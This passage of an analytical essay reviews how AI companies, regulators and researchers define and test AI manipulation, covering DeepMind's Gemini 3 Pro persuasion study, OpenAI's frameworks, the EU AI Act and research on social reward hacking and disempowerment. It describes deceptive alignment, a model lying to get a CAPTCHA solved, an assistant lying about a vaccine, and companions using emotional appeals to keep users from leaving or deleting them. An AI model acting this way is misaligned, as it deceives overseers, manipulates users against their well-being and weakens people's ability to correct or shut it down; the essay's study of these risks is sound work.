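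Several of these terms leave a lot to the company's judgement. "Additional" means relative to a world without generative AI, but the framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or give a numerical threshold for "severe".

The level covers one of three kinds of misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind defines misuse as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm, which includes a propagandist using a chatbot to manipulate voters. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings to flatter them involves no threat actor. The other half of the framework, on misalignment, is concerned with models that speed up AI research or escape human control. Unintended manipulation of ordinary users, which Kenton and colleagues worried about in 2021, fits neither half well. Google DeepMind leaves such risks to its wider responsibility practices.

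If a model reaches the level, the company may release it only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk based on a "safety case", a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. That body may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. The framework also recommends a level of security against theft of the model. Version 3.1 raised that level to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but the company argues against anything much more expensive, because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself.

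Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. There is one for weapons and one for models that can evade oversight, but none for manipulation. A model that helped fraudsters do significant but not severe harm would therefore not reach any threshold in the framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower levels as a way to act before a risk becomes severe. It also criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release or when the company will consult outsiders. These omissions matter most for a threshold as loosely worded as the higher one for manipulation.

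### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the first detailed application of the threshold. The company tested how often the model uses manipulative cues (propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (efficacy).

To measure propensity, the company had Gemini 3 Pro advise a second chatbot, which played a user with a decision to make. In one condition, the company told the model only to help. In the other, it told the model to push a particular position and gave it a set of manipulative mechanisms it could use. The company then counted the cues in these conversations and in the transcripts from the efficacy study.

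The efficacy study recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. The researchers also recorded whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition, and compared the groups by an odds ratio. If 40 of 100 people signed after the chatbot and 30 of 100 after the flashcards, the ratio would be

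$$\frac{40/60}{30/70} \approx 1.56$$

and a ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot made no difference.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results were not near the alert threshold, which comes before the critical capability level and prompts a closer look. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level.

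The study was too small to rule out a real difference between the models. If the 421 people were split evenly, each model had about 210. With about half of each group signing a petition, a standard test would count a gap between the groups as significant only if it reached nearly 10 percentage points. The study would probably miss a five-point gap, which would amount to half a million people among ten million users. The verdict depends on the alert threshold, which the report does not give, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the result was.

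Results from a few petitions are also weak evidence about other subjects. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that in the company's later experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, a model's success in one domain did not predict its success in another.

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. This is evidence about what the model will write for a malicious user, but not about whether anyone would believe it.

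In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still had a full report of this kind only for Gemini 3 Pro, and referred readers to shorter model cards for summaries of other results.

### What remains of process harm

The Gemini report draws its account of the risk from El-Sayed and colleagues, including their distinction between process harm and outcome harm. It then sets process harm aside in one sentence: "Because of its capability-focused nature, the FSF focuses on outcome harms." This justification is weak because bypassing someone's reasoning is as much a capability as causing financial loss, and a company could set a threshold for either.

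Google DeepMind still uses some of the 2024 work, whose mechanisms supplied the tactics in the model's instructions and the list of cues to count. But the company relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is near the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when instructed only to help. By the standards of the 2024 paper, this raised the risk of process harm. The company found no sign that people were more easily swayed, promised to monitor the behaviour, and did not change its assessment of the model against the threshold.

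An outside test also measured attempts to persuade, not their effects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that in August 2025 four leading models, including two Gemini models, tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics almost every time. According to its subtitle, GPT and Claude models have since improved and Gemini has got worse.

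The efficacy study does not measure outcome harm directly either. It measures influence, from which the company has to infer harm. Donating to a cause or signing a petition usually hurts nobody, and a participant whom the chatbot convinced with good arguments counts as much as one whom it frightened. Suppose 30% of people sign after reading flashcards, 45% after talking to a model that uses only accurate arguments, and 35% after talking to one that relies on fear. The first model would look three times as dangerous as the second, because it raised the signing rate by 15 percentage points rather than 5. Yet an ethicist would worry only about the model that relies on fear, and so should anyone worried about misuse, since fraudsters can seldom make their case with accurate arguments.

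Companies still have defensible reasons to set the threshold this way. A threat actor will tell the model to manipulate, so whether its attempts succeed matters more than whether it manipulates unprompted. A threshold based on severe harm also lets a company judge manipulation on the same scale as weapons and cyberattacks. And a threshold for process harm might not work as a warning, because the dark patterns that Kran and colleagues elicited suggest that existing models would already have crossed it.

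Companies also have a self-interested reason to limit severe misuse rather than process harm. A limit on process harm could apply to ordinary features of a commercial chatbot, such as its warmth or its tendency to prolong conversations, while a limit on severe misuse does not affect the product until extreme misuse becomes possible. El-Sayed and colleagues had argued for prioritising process harm, partly because companies can act on it more easily.

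King's public account of the work blurs the distinction further. She describes harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices", which requires both a bad method and a bad result. Under the 2024 definition, a reply could be manipulative even if the user then made a good choice.

When a reporter asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a company representative cited its evaluations and human studies, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. These measure the danger but do not reduce it.

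### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does a similar job to Google DeepMind's document, and until April 2025 it included persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm;
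- measurable: tests can follow the relevant capability closely;
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it.

OpenAI writes that persuasion does not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It does not discuss the other criteria, but persuasion would be hard to fit to several of them. Governments ran online influence campaigns well before 2021. Election campaigns work slowly, and opponents can respond to them. Google DeepMind similarly noted slowness and social defences, but used this observation to choose a security level for manipulation rather than to exclude it.

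OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that persuasion risks would instead be handled through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It adds that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company trains them to follow it. The version in force that April prohibited the model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. This rule is closer to process harm than anything in Google DeepMind's threshold, because it concerns the method and applies to every user. But it governs the model's behaviour, and no test result under it obliges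 OpenAI to hold back a release. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics of the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a worrying pattern in which companies stop prioritising a risk just as their systems come close to posing it.

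Radsch's objection is the most fundamental because it challenges the standard itself, not only its application. A chatbot that persuades one lonely teenager to harm himself will never meet a threshold that starts at thousands of casualties. OpenAI could reply that its other policies cover such a case, and the framework does note that the company's other safety work deals with smaller harms, but it doesn't establish how well those policies work.

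An anonymous safety researcher defended the change to Goldman and Kahn. He said persuasion is a vaguer risk than help with weapons or hacking, and harder to test before release. Google DeepMind's study later that year partly answers his objection, because a company can run such a test before release with a few hundred people. But the result is only an indirect measure of the harm it is supposed to predict.

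Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update that flattered its users. The old category might not have caught it, because Goldman and Kahn describe that category as covering models that could help swing elections or produce effective propaganda, whereas the update mostly told people that they were already right.

### Technique and harm in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses both halves of the 2024 distinction. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if these conditions also hold:

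1. the technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
2. it leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
3. the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The first condition is close to process harm and the third is outcome harm, and a case must meet both. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

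| What an AI system does | Banned technique? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely tells a guest that one room is left, and she pays €40 more | Yes, if purposeful | No | No |
| Falsely tells a borrower that a ruinous loan offer ends tonight, and he loses his home | Yes, if purposeful | Yes | Yes |
| Gives sound diet advice, and the user develops an eating disorder | No | Yes | No |

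EU consumer law already protects the hotel guest by forbidding misleading claims about availability. But damage to her reasoning is not enough by itself for the AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues would call that damage a process harm in its own right.

The Act's threshold for harm is far lower than Google DeepMind's. Significant harm to one person is enough, and the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. This helps with a case that the 2024 definition left open, in which a companion chatbot isolates someone through hundreds of slight nudges. The preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the ban, unlike Susser and colleagues' definition, does not depend on covertness.

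The rule is weakest on intention. According to the preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, but the word "purposefully" still describes the technique, and it is unclear whose purpose counts when a chatbot picks up a tactic from users' ratings. A regulator could argue that a company makes the purpose its own if it keeps rewarding the tactic after learning about it. The company could answer that it was only rewarding the chatbot for satisfying customers.

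### A proposal to define the Act's terms

While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that the draft lacked precise definitions, and proposed their own. Matija Franklin later co-wrote the 2024 DeepMind paper.

They defined subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. These are three of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues had described that year, and the Act has its own test for the fourth, harm. Incentives are useful to a regulator because investigators can look at what a company rewarded in training, which is easier than establishing a program's purpose. The scope of the definitions depends on how the three combine. If a technique needs all of them, a guilt trip that a model learned from novels is excluded because no incentive produced it. If any one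 is enough, the definitions cover every sales assistant with a reward for selling, including the honest ones.

Franklin and colleagues also wanted the Act to protect preferences as well as behaviour, since each shapes the other. A recommender that slowly changes what someone enjoys may never cause a specific decision that a court could examine. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI system's influence. The third requirement would make the Act's test circular. The Act bans manipulative techniques only when they impair informed decisions, and if an informed decision is by definition free of manipulation, every manipulative technique meets that condition.

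They also argued for protecting people's whole psychometric profile, which is everything that psychological tests or data might reveal about them. A European Parliament draft had mentioned personality traits in the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people, but the final text, Article 5(1)(b), lists only age, disability, and social or economic situation. The ban would therefore mostly not cover a chatbot that frightens anxious people into buying burglar alarms, unless their anxiety amounts to a disability. The final Act does not define "manipulative" either. The European Commission issued guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts.

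### The Code of Practice, and manipulation's return at OpenAI

Article 5 governs particular systems and uses. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice for the general-purpose models that such systems are built on. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament had complained that an earlier draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional.

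The final Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes this risk as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so covert influence increases the risk, but influence need not be covert to count. Because persuasion is a listed means, a campaign of true statements might qualify if it distorted people's beliefs. The mention of decision-makers also points to the danger of a model misleading a single minister or central banker, which a study of 610 paid volunteers would miss.

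The category has since spread to other companies' documents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The category also returned at OpenAI in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law. The framework defines the risk in words close to the Code's, as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

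OpenAI gives each of the other three risks a scale with three tiers of capability, but has no such scale for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and, unlike with the other risks, does not estimate the probability or severity of harm before release. It argues that monitoring after release deals better with many manipulation risks, particularly influence operations.

The argument is a good one for influence operations. A campaign might ask a chatbot for 500 letters to newspapers, each in a different voice. The letters may be harmless individually, and only the pattern across accounts reveals the campaign. No test before release could detect that pattern. However, this kind of monitoring can't show whether the letters changed anyone's mind, and it would miss a chatbot that manipulates its own users without a campaign behind it.

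## Influence within long relationships: DeepMind's assistants report and socioaffective alignment

Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm and the EU's ban requires significant harm, so both depend on harm that investigators can identify. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year may change a great deal without any single identifiable harm. Two joint works deal with this gradual influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) considers assistants that plan and carry out tasks from instructions in ordinary language. The report has 57 authors, nearly all of them at Google, and appeared in the same month as El-Sayed and colleagues' paper on persuasion. In 2025 Iason Gabriel, its first author, joined four researchers from outside Google to write about people who feel that they have a relationship with an AI system.

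### Alignment among four parties

While alignment researchers often picture one AI system serving one person or group, Gabriel and colleagues describe four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms someone and benefits nobody.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
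| Assistant | User | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | It manipulates the user in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | It helps the user dominate other people |
| Developer | User | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | It earns money while weakening valuable institutions |
| Society | User | It restricts the user too much for the sake of national security |
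| Nobody | User | It breaks and hurts the user |
| Nobody | Society | It treats people unfairly and no one is better off |

This account covers more than the one Kenton and colleagues gave in 2021. Misspecification explained the lying booking assistant only if the hotel wanted honest sales. Under the four-party account, the assistant is misaligned whether or not the hotel wanted them, because it harms the guest either to earn reward or to benefit the hotel. A guilt trip that a model learned from novels also counts as misalignment if it hurts the user, even though nobody gains from it. Gabriel and colleagues assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, so an assistant's gain matters only because it harms someone else.

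The account is so broad that an assistant that manipulates its user and one that simply breaks are both misaligned, so it identifies who wrongs whom but does not define manipulation. It also needs a standard for what counts as "disproportionately." Gabriel and colleagues argue that the principles for judging how much each party may gain should come from fair public deliberation. They observe that developers often choose such principles privately, from a mixture of company guidelines, legal texts and human rights documents.

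DeepMind's assistants report defines an assistant as aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects. Susser and colleagues described a friend who secretly steers someone into exercising and eating well. An assistant that did this would not meet the definition, even if the user became healthier, so the definition includes the ethics tradition's objection to hidden help. Its weak point is that expectations can change. After a year with an AI companion that flatters her, a user may ask for flattery and expect it.

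### The safety chapter and the influence chapter

Different teams wrote the chapters of the assistants report, but Gabriel and Geoff Keeling worked on both chapters that deal with deception and manipulation.

| | Safety chapter | Influence chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Kenton, Krakovna, Rieser, Keeling, Gabriel | El-Sayed, Brown, Keeling, McCroskery, Law, Manzini, Franklin, Shanahan, Klenk, Gabriel |
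| Manipulation | No definition; the word describes particular incidents | Influence that, at least in typical cases, bypasses a person's rational capabilities |
| Deception | No general definition; "deceptive alignment" means hiding a goal during training | A strategy aimed at making someone form a false belief |
| Main victim of deception | The people who train and oversee the system | The user |
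| "Autonomy" | The machine's freedom to act without people | The person's ability to govern herself |

The influence team's account of manipulation repeats much of the wording in the 2024 persuasion paper, including the clause about degrading a person's decision-making. It adds that manipulation may result from developers' intent, a misspecified objective, personalisation that builds trust, or a design meant to keep people engaged. The 2021 theory of manipulation thus becomes one explanation among several. Michael Klenk, whose counterexamples had challenged the idea that manipulation must be hidden, was on this team, and a footnote accordingly describes covertness as common but not necessary.

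The safety team was more interested in how a system could come to have the wrong goal. One of its examples is an assistant that schedules meetings. During training the user likes to meet in restaurants, and the assistant learns to book restaurants instead of to satisfy the user. When a pandemic begins, the user wants to avoid restaurants. The assistant lies about how well a vaccine works, and the user goes to the meeting and falls ill. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Kenton and colleagues had warned of it in 2021 without using the name. Better ratings would not have prevented it, because every rating during training was correct.

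Deceptive alignment is a more troubling version that nobody had observed when the report appeared. Suppose a system has acquired a goal $G$ that differs from the reward $R$, and understands that it is in training. Because training would change it if it pursued $G$ openly, it does well on $R$ until its developers release it, and then pursues $G$. It has misled its developers, and users might notice nothing wrong for a long time.

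Both teams discuss the model that pretended to have poor eyesight so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The safety team presents it as a model that knew it was a machine, planned a lie and carried it out. The influence team calls it manipulation and uses it to illustrate a lack of transparency about goals. Neither team applies the four-party account, which would have helped because the model deceived an outsider to complete its task. The person who solved the puzzle was a hired worker, not the model's user.

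The teams also give different answers on whether an assistant can deceive at all. The influence team doubts that current assistants can literally intend to create a false belief. The safety team writes that today's assistants are already capable of strategic deception, and refers readers to the influence chapter. A footnote in that chapter narrows the gap by pointing to work that gives "intention" a technical meaning suited to AI systems, which the safety team also cites. But the report doesn't reconcile the two positions.

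The influence team did most of the borrowing between the chapters. It recommends causal analysis of incentives, interpretability and AI help for human raters, all of which the safety team explains in more detail. The safety team refers readers to the influence chapter but takes no standard from it. In its scheduling example, the safety team treats the user getting sick as the harm and does not consider the damage to his reasoning.

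### Attachment and consent

A third chapter, by Arianna Manzini, Gabriel, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and three others, is about what makes a relationship with an assistant inappropriate. It draws on four values that people expect of human relationships: benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care. As the influence team also points out, a sales pitch is normal from a shop but not from a friend or a therapist. The same pitch from an assistant can therefore become objectionable when the user starts to see the assistant as a companion.

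Manzini's team is concerned about emotional dependence, meaning attachment so strong that the user finds it difficult or impossible to leave the assistant. Such a user may go along with the assistant's suggestions because he fears losing it. A human friend who exploited him would risk his anger or disappointment, but an assistant has no feelings for him to hurt. The team recommends that developers never deliberately create dependence, for instance by having an assistant tell the user it missed him, and that they study how therapists combine friendliness with emotional distance.

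Consent is harder to get over a long period than in a single exchange. Medical ethics requires a person to be capable of consenting, to know the relevant facts and to choose freely. Users who accept the terms of service on the first day can't know how the assistant will have changed their interests a year later, and by then they may not be free to stop using it. The team wants research into forms of consent that people can renew without being overwhelmed by requests.

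Some harms in this chapter involve no manipulation. In early 2023, the company behind Replika, an app that offers AI companions, removed some of the companions' features, and users described losing a partner or a best friend. None of the definitions of manipulation covers this, since the company was reducing its chatbots' influence. Manzini's team argues that developers whose products meet a need for companionship take on duties of care similar to those of doctors and therapists.

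### Social reward hacking

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a user's feelings about an AI system alter what alignment researchers use to guide it. In their account, a standard alignment process turns a description of what people want into a reward function and uses their judgements of the system's performance as the reward signal. Researchers usually treat these wants and judgements as fixed before the system is introduced. But someone who becomes attached to a chatbot may come to want different things and judge its replies differently, so the system would then partly shape the preferences and judgements used to align it.

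"Socioaffective alignment" is their name for aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence. They expect the problem to grow as assistants remember more about their users and do more for them, because memory makes an assistant seem irreplaceable and help with daily tasks creates dependence. Whether the AI system feels anything makes little difference, since the user's belief in a relationship is enough to affect them.

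Kirk and colleagues' central idea is social reward hacking, which combines reward hacking with social engineering. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it will have more to clean up. Social engineering is a computer security term for fraud that works by gaining someone's trust, as romance scams do. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses social and relational cues to shape what users want and perceive, and so satisfies short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, while harming their long-term psychological well-being.

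Their examples include sycophancy and companions that use emotional appeals to stop users from leaving, as Replika chatbots did when they discouraged people from deleting the app. AI safety researchers already have a principle against this, corrigibility, which requires a system to let people correct it or shut it down. Attachment can defeat the principle even when the system doesn't resist, because the user can't bear to shut it down.

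Companies may also encourage this behaviour on purpose. Replika's chief executive once asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. Kirk and colleagues nonetheless think the worst cases may be those that neither the system nor the user intends, because people know how to guard against a fraudster but not against a side effect of a relationship they enjoy.

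### Present and future well-being

Suppose a companion chatbot is trained with a reward for each minute of conversation. Its user mentions that he might go out to see a friend. If the chatbot wishes him a good time, he logs off after two minutes. If it tells him it will miss him, he stays for twenty. Training on this reward will make the second reply more common.

Whether the second reply is bad for him depends on how much his future counts. Let the pleasant evening be worth 1 point, and let the neglected friendship cost him 0.1 points on each of the next 30 evenings. If each later evening counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the reply is worth

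$$1 - 0.1\sum_{t=1}^{30}\delta^{t}$$

points to him. When every evening counts equally, $\delta = 1$ and he ends up 2 points worse off. When each evening counts 10% less than the last, $\delta = 0.9$ and he comes out about 0.14 points ahead. A company could defend the same reply or condemn it simply by choosing a discount rate.

Kirk and colleagues do not specify the rate. They present the conflict between present and future as one of three dilemmas within a single person, each linked to a psychological need. This one concerns competence, because an assistant that does everything immediately may keep its user from learning. They suggest some deliberate inconvenience might help.

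The dilemma about autonomy is deeper. If the companion gradually changes what its user values, he may later approve of the evenings he spent with it, even though his earlier self would have objected. It isn't obvious which judgment should count. Klenk's imagined system that teaches people to approve of being tricked raises the same problem. Kirk and colleagues want users to recognise patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them", but this helps only if users still have some of their original values when they reflect.

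The remaining dilemma is that an AI companion may comfort a lonely person but also make other people seem tiresome by comparison. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that loneliness or poor relationships often come before strong attachment to an AI system. Researchers who find that heavy users are lonely therefore can't assume that the chatbot caused their loneliness.

### Whether social reward hacking is one concept

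Social reward hacking combines a mechanism from alignment research with a standard of harm from outside that field. A case must have both, connected by a conflict between the reward and the user's well-being. The three causes in the 2021 definition, by contrast, were alternatives. Noggle's objection to joining trickery and pressure with an "or" therefore doesn't apply to social reward hacking.

The combination also changes the meaning of reward hacking. Normally the designers' intentions determine what counts as hacking, so a companion that keeps people talking is working as planned if its company wants that. Kirk and colleagues define hacking by the user's well-being instead, so this companion would count as reward hacking. An alignment researcher who accepts their definition accepts that a system can hack its reward while doing what its makers want. This merges the two fields more substantially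 than cross-references between chapters of one report do.

Carroll and colleagues' maths program is acceptable because it increases students' competence, and neither an ethicist nor an alignment researcher would object to it. Their model that imitates novels falls outside the definition because no reward is involved, but its user still has grounds for complaint.

The standard of harm is also less typical of the ethics tradition than it seems. Long-term psychological well-being is an outcome, and Kirk and colleagues base their account of it on a psychological theory of basic needs, one of which is autonomy. If an assistant used false affection to get a user to exercise and the user thrived, this would not count as social reward hacking, though Susser and colleagues would still object. Because the merged concept uses a standard that researchers can measure over time, it loses the idea of process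 harm.

### What detection would require

To show that social reward hacking is occurring, researchers would need to make three comparisons for a given cue $c$, such as telling a user that the chatbot will miss him. Let $R$ be the reward and $W$ the user's well-being some months later.

$$P(c \mid \text{trained on } R) > P(c \mid \text{not trained on } R)$$

$$E[R \mid c] > E[R \mid \text{no } c]$$

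$$E[W \mid c] < E[W \mid \text{no } c]$$

To establish harm, researchers have to show that training on the reward makes the cue more common, that the cue earns more reward, and that people who receive it end up worse off than they would have been without it. The last comparison is fair only if researchers assign the cue at random, since lonely people may seek it out. Kirk and colleagues call for studies of real people in natural settings, whereas the experiment by Williams and colleagues used simulated users. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some of this evidence.

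*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained partly on users' reactions to its messages overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which had often earned a Love reaction. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% after moderate training on this signal, and to 2.8% after aggressive training. Reducing the weight of the signal limited the problem. The phrase is affectionate but ends the conversation, so a company that rewarded long chats might have trained its chatbot to prolong them instead. These figures describe replies and can't show whether anyone was worse off.

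*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to vary the cue directly. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The study reports that the effects of relationships with AI depend on dose and exposure, so a test that used one brief conversation might miss them. This method can show how a trait affects people, but not whether ordinary training produces it.

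*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closest to measuring the long-term harm. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people statistically mediated the link. This is the pattern Kirk and colleagues feared. However, 63% of the original group did not return, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. Two surveys also can't establish the order of companionship, less human contact and lower well-being. Users chose whether to have a companion, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

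*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) examines AI companions that resist when users try to leave. It calls these tactics "relationship-based" deceptive patterns and traces them to older website designs, such as messages that shame people for declining an offer. It also reports that companion platforms are finding ways to charge for conversation, including limits on how much dialogue users get. If every extra message can bring in money, developers have a reason to reward cues that keep people talking, though users' reports can't show whether any company did so in training.

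Company data could narrow some of these gaps. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several periods instead of a single positive reaction. The developer can then see when a model increases one behaviour while reducing another, and can penalise it. For the companion that keeps its user at home, the predictions might show a longer chat tonight but fewer visits to the companion next month. A behaviour log would not show whether he visited less because he was unhappy or because he was out with his friend.

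For a full test, researchers would train only one of two versions of a companion to prolong conversations, randomly assign users to each version, and follow their well-being and friendships for months. They would give half the participants a system they expect to do harm. They would also have to take the companion away when the study ended, and the reactions of Replika's users suggest that this could hurt the people most attached to it.

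## Disempowerment in real conversations: Anthropic's 2026 study

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can study its users' past conversations as well as run experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million of these conversations for signs that Claude was weakening people's hold on their own beliefs, values and actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were from outside the company. Anthropic's alignment team published a summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, on 28 January 2026, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, later accepted the paper as a poster.

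### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions do not fit her values.

A conversation with an AI system disempowers a person to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. The study defines values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

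Anthropic's 2026 study gives the example of a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the site is scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts but come under pressure, without noticing it, to rank economic need above nature, contrary to her own view. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, and submit one that misstates her position.

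In that last version, a clumsy paragraph is enough to disempower her without anyone manipulating her. The assistant can be honest, its designers can have rewarded nothing improper, and she asked for the draft.

The definition leaves out several common worries. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she still sees the world accurately and can act on her values. Following a doctor's advice is not disempowering in itself either.

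### Gradual disempowerment and authenticity

The word "disempowerment" comes from research on AI safety. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and three others argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI system. AI systems would gradually outcompete people at work and in producing culture. Economies and cultures would then depend less on people, who would have less power to keep them in line with human values. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than a single system.

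Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual conversations could feed into this process. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with people who use AI assistants. If those workers are faster but their work reflects their own values less, more and more economic and cultural output will drift away from what anyone wanted. The study of 1.5 million conversations doesn't test this conjecture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario among others, points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The Anthropic study measures present use, so it doesn't need this assumption, but it also offers the scenario little support.

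Sharma and colleagues cite Carina Prunkl for the idea of authenticity. She distinguishes two kinds of autonomy: pursuing goals that are truly one's own, and being able to pursue goals effectively. They add an accurate view of the world as a requirement, since a person can sincerely follow her own values while being badly wrong about the facts. They also draw on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who wanted therapy to restore people's ability to sense their own values and act on them. They conclude from this that an assistant that replaces a user's judgement with its own risks disempowering her, however good its values are.

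That conclusion is close to what Susser and colleagues said about the friend who secretly improves someone's habits. But the paper does not cite their work, Noggle's, or DeepMind's 2021 and 2024 papers on manipulation. Sharma and colleagues arrived at a similar concern for autonomy largely through psychotherapy and spiritual writing.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

A transcript seldom reveals a user's deepest values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about his illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it. Newspapers and websites tended to confuse potential with actual disempowerment. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reported that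 one conversation in 1,300 "led to reality distortion", although the figure counts conversations that could have done so.

For beliefs, disempowerment potential means that the chatbot's replies could distort the user's picture of the world. For value judgements and actions, it means that the user hands over moral judgements or value-laden decisions. The researchers counted disempowerment as "actualized" only when the transcript contained evidence of it, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Potential roughly corresponds to propensity in Google DeepMind's experiments, and actualized disempowerment to efficacy, but Anthropic's study had no comparison group.

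They also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowerment themselves but may make it more likely:

- authority projection, when a user places the AI above herself, for example by calling it "Master" and asking permission to sleep;
- attachment, such as treating it as a spouse;
- reliance and dependency, when she can't get through the day without it;
- vulnerability, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

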